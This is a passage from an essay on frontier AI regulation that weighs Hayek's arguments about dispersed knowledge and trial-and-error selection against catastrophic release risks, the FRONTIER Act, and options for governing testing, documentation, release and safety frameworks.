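Disclosure has limits, however. Some of what developers know is skill, such as how to get the best performance out of a model in a test, and written reports convey skill poorly. An inspector who works alongside the company's staff will learn more, as METR did during its eight weeks at Anthropic. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had no answer to disclose when it could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold in biology.

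Other relevant knowledge is dispersed, above all knowledge of what people do with a model and what it is worth to them. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, under which private verifiers would have to assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits depend on what millions of users will do with the model, and Hayek thought no central body could have that kind of knowledge. A verifier could more easily judge whether the safeguards keep the risk below a stated level, although somebody would have to choose the level.

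The economist Daron Acemoglu made a broader argument about knowledge in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He considered two ways AI might undermine Hayek. One is that a central planner with powerful enough AI could process all the information that markets now process. Acemoglu called this criticism superficial because it ignores the danger of concentrating power. His example was the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which Stalin caused, but not by miscalculating. Acemoglu said the criticism also ignores Hayek's concern with how people create information, as well as use it, when they adapt to change.

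Acemoglu took more seriously the possibility that AI will centralise information within the market. He pointed out that two large companies, Google and Microsoft, were leading its development, and that much of humanity might get its information from the same model. If so, an unregulated market may not keep knowledge decentralised, and someone who agrees with Hayek about the value of decentralisation might have to support regulation to preserve it.

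Hayek's defenders reply that planners lack more than computing power. Sternberg's reasons are that the relevant facts keep changing and that much of what people know about their own skills and preferences cannot be reliably detected or predicted. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which AI collates very well, from knowledge, which people discover by acting in a particular situation. Davidson concludes that AI does not make central planning more workable, either for a country or within a firm.

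That description of AI looks dated now that models have discovered new weaknesses in cryptography. The point about preferences holds up better. But all of this argues against an AI planner, an idea Acemoglu had already rejected, and doesn't address the worry about concentration. The leading companies have changed since 2023, but there are still only a few.

Acemoglu's argument supports making the leading companies share what they know and keeping the market open to new competitors. It gives little support to moving those companies' decisions to a government office, because that would centralise decision-making further.

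### Does trial and error work when one error could be a catastrophe?

Hayek's other main reason for trusting practice was selection, in which groups try different rules and the better ones spread. One of Sternberg's examples is cassava, a root that contains cyanide but is a staple food in much of the developing world. Groups that discovered by accident how to prepare it safely were more likely to survive, and others learned from them.

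Selection could improve how groups prepared cassava because a group that did it badly poisoned only itself. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the disease would also kill people in countries with excellent rules.

Developers would struggle to learn from experience whether a safety practice keeps the chance of catastrophe at or below 1% per release. To be 95% confident that it does, they would need about 300 releases in a row without a catastrophe. But if the true chance is 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 releases will end in catastrophe. Ten developers with four releases a year each would also need seven and a half years to reach 300, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the latest ones.

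*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the usual practice of releasing a product and then fixing it may fail. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers find it difficult to prevent misuse of a deployed model or to stop the capabilities from spreading. Sternberg also describes a London street where planners removed the traffic barriers and a later survey recorded no accidents. If there had been accidents, the planners could have put the barriers back, but a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

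In his argument about unseen losses, Hayek worried that officials would prefer a certain, visible benefit to the mere chance of preventing an unknown loss. When a company decides whether to release a model, that benefit is usually the revenue from launching it, while catastrophic harm is a remote possibility. The bias that could lead officials to restrict too much could therefore also lead companies to release too much.

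Developers can still use trial and error. They can learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe, as they did in the summer of 2026, when the damage was limited and the lessons spread within weeks. They can also release a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone. Both methods depend on people outside the company learning about small failures, which is another argument for requiring companies to report failures, including near misses.

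Governments also learn by trial and error, and advocates of restraint are right to be wary of a single national rule. If the government makes a bad safety practice compulsory, every developer has to adopt it, including any that had a better one. The FRONTIER Act would reduce experimentation in regulation by stopping states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill partly makes up for this with yearly reviews, and a verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. However, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

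### What each approach implies for the four groups of norms

| | Testing | Documentation | Release | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Developers decide, under pressure from customers and courts | Voluntary | Developers decide | Voluntary company policies |
| Private governance | Private bodies set methods and revise them | Industry templates | Developers decide, but a certificate reduces their liability | Private bodies certify them |
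| Compulsory disclosure | Developers choose methods and must report results | The law sets minimum contents and requires incident reports | Developers decide, after publishing their evidence | Developers write them, publish them and must follow them |
| Binding duties | Government sets minimum tests and may run them itself | Reports also go to a regulator, who can ask for more | Government can stop a release | Government sets minimum safeguards |

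The best choice probably differs for each column. There is a strong case for leaving testing methods to practice, because they change quickly, much of the skill is hard to write down, and a statute from 2025 would not have required anyone to check the internet connection. The decision whether to test at all is different, because skipping a test saves the company money and puts other people at risk. So legislators have good reason to require tests and outside checks, but little reason to specify the exercises.

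Documentation, at least of accidents and test results, is the easiest case for legislation. The relevant knowledge is concentrated, disclosure costs little compared with training a model, and voluntary disclosure has been declining. A legislature can leave the format to developers and standards bodies, which have their own reasons to agree on one.

Disclosure alone is not enough for safety frameworks, because a company that must keep its promises has a reason to make fewer. A minimum standard would limit how little a company could promise, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly review is a sensible way to keep that standard up to date. The regulator would still have to find out what a good minimum is, and a good starting point would be the safeguards that several companies already use.

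Release is the area where a mistake could do the most harm, whether the law does too little or too much. A government that relies on restraint can't stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that could help to kill thousands of people, and a lawsuit afterwards would come too late. But a government that can block any model for secret reasons could use that power to reward its friends. A power to block releases is easiest to defend if the criteria are public, each order expires, a court can review it quickly, and any other model with the same dangerous ability is treated the same way.
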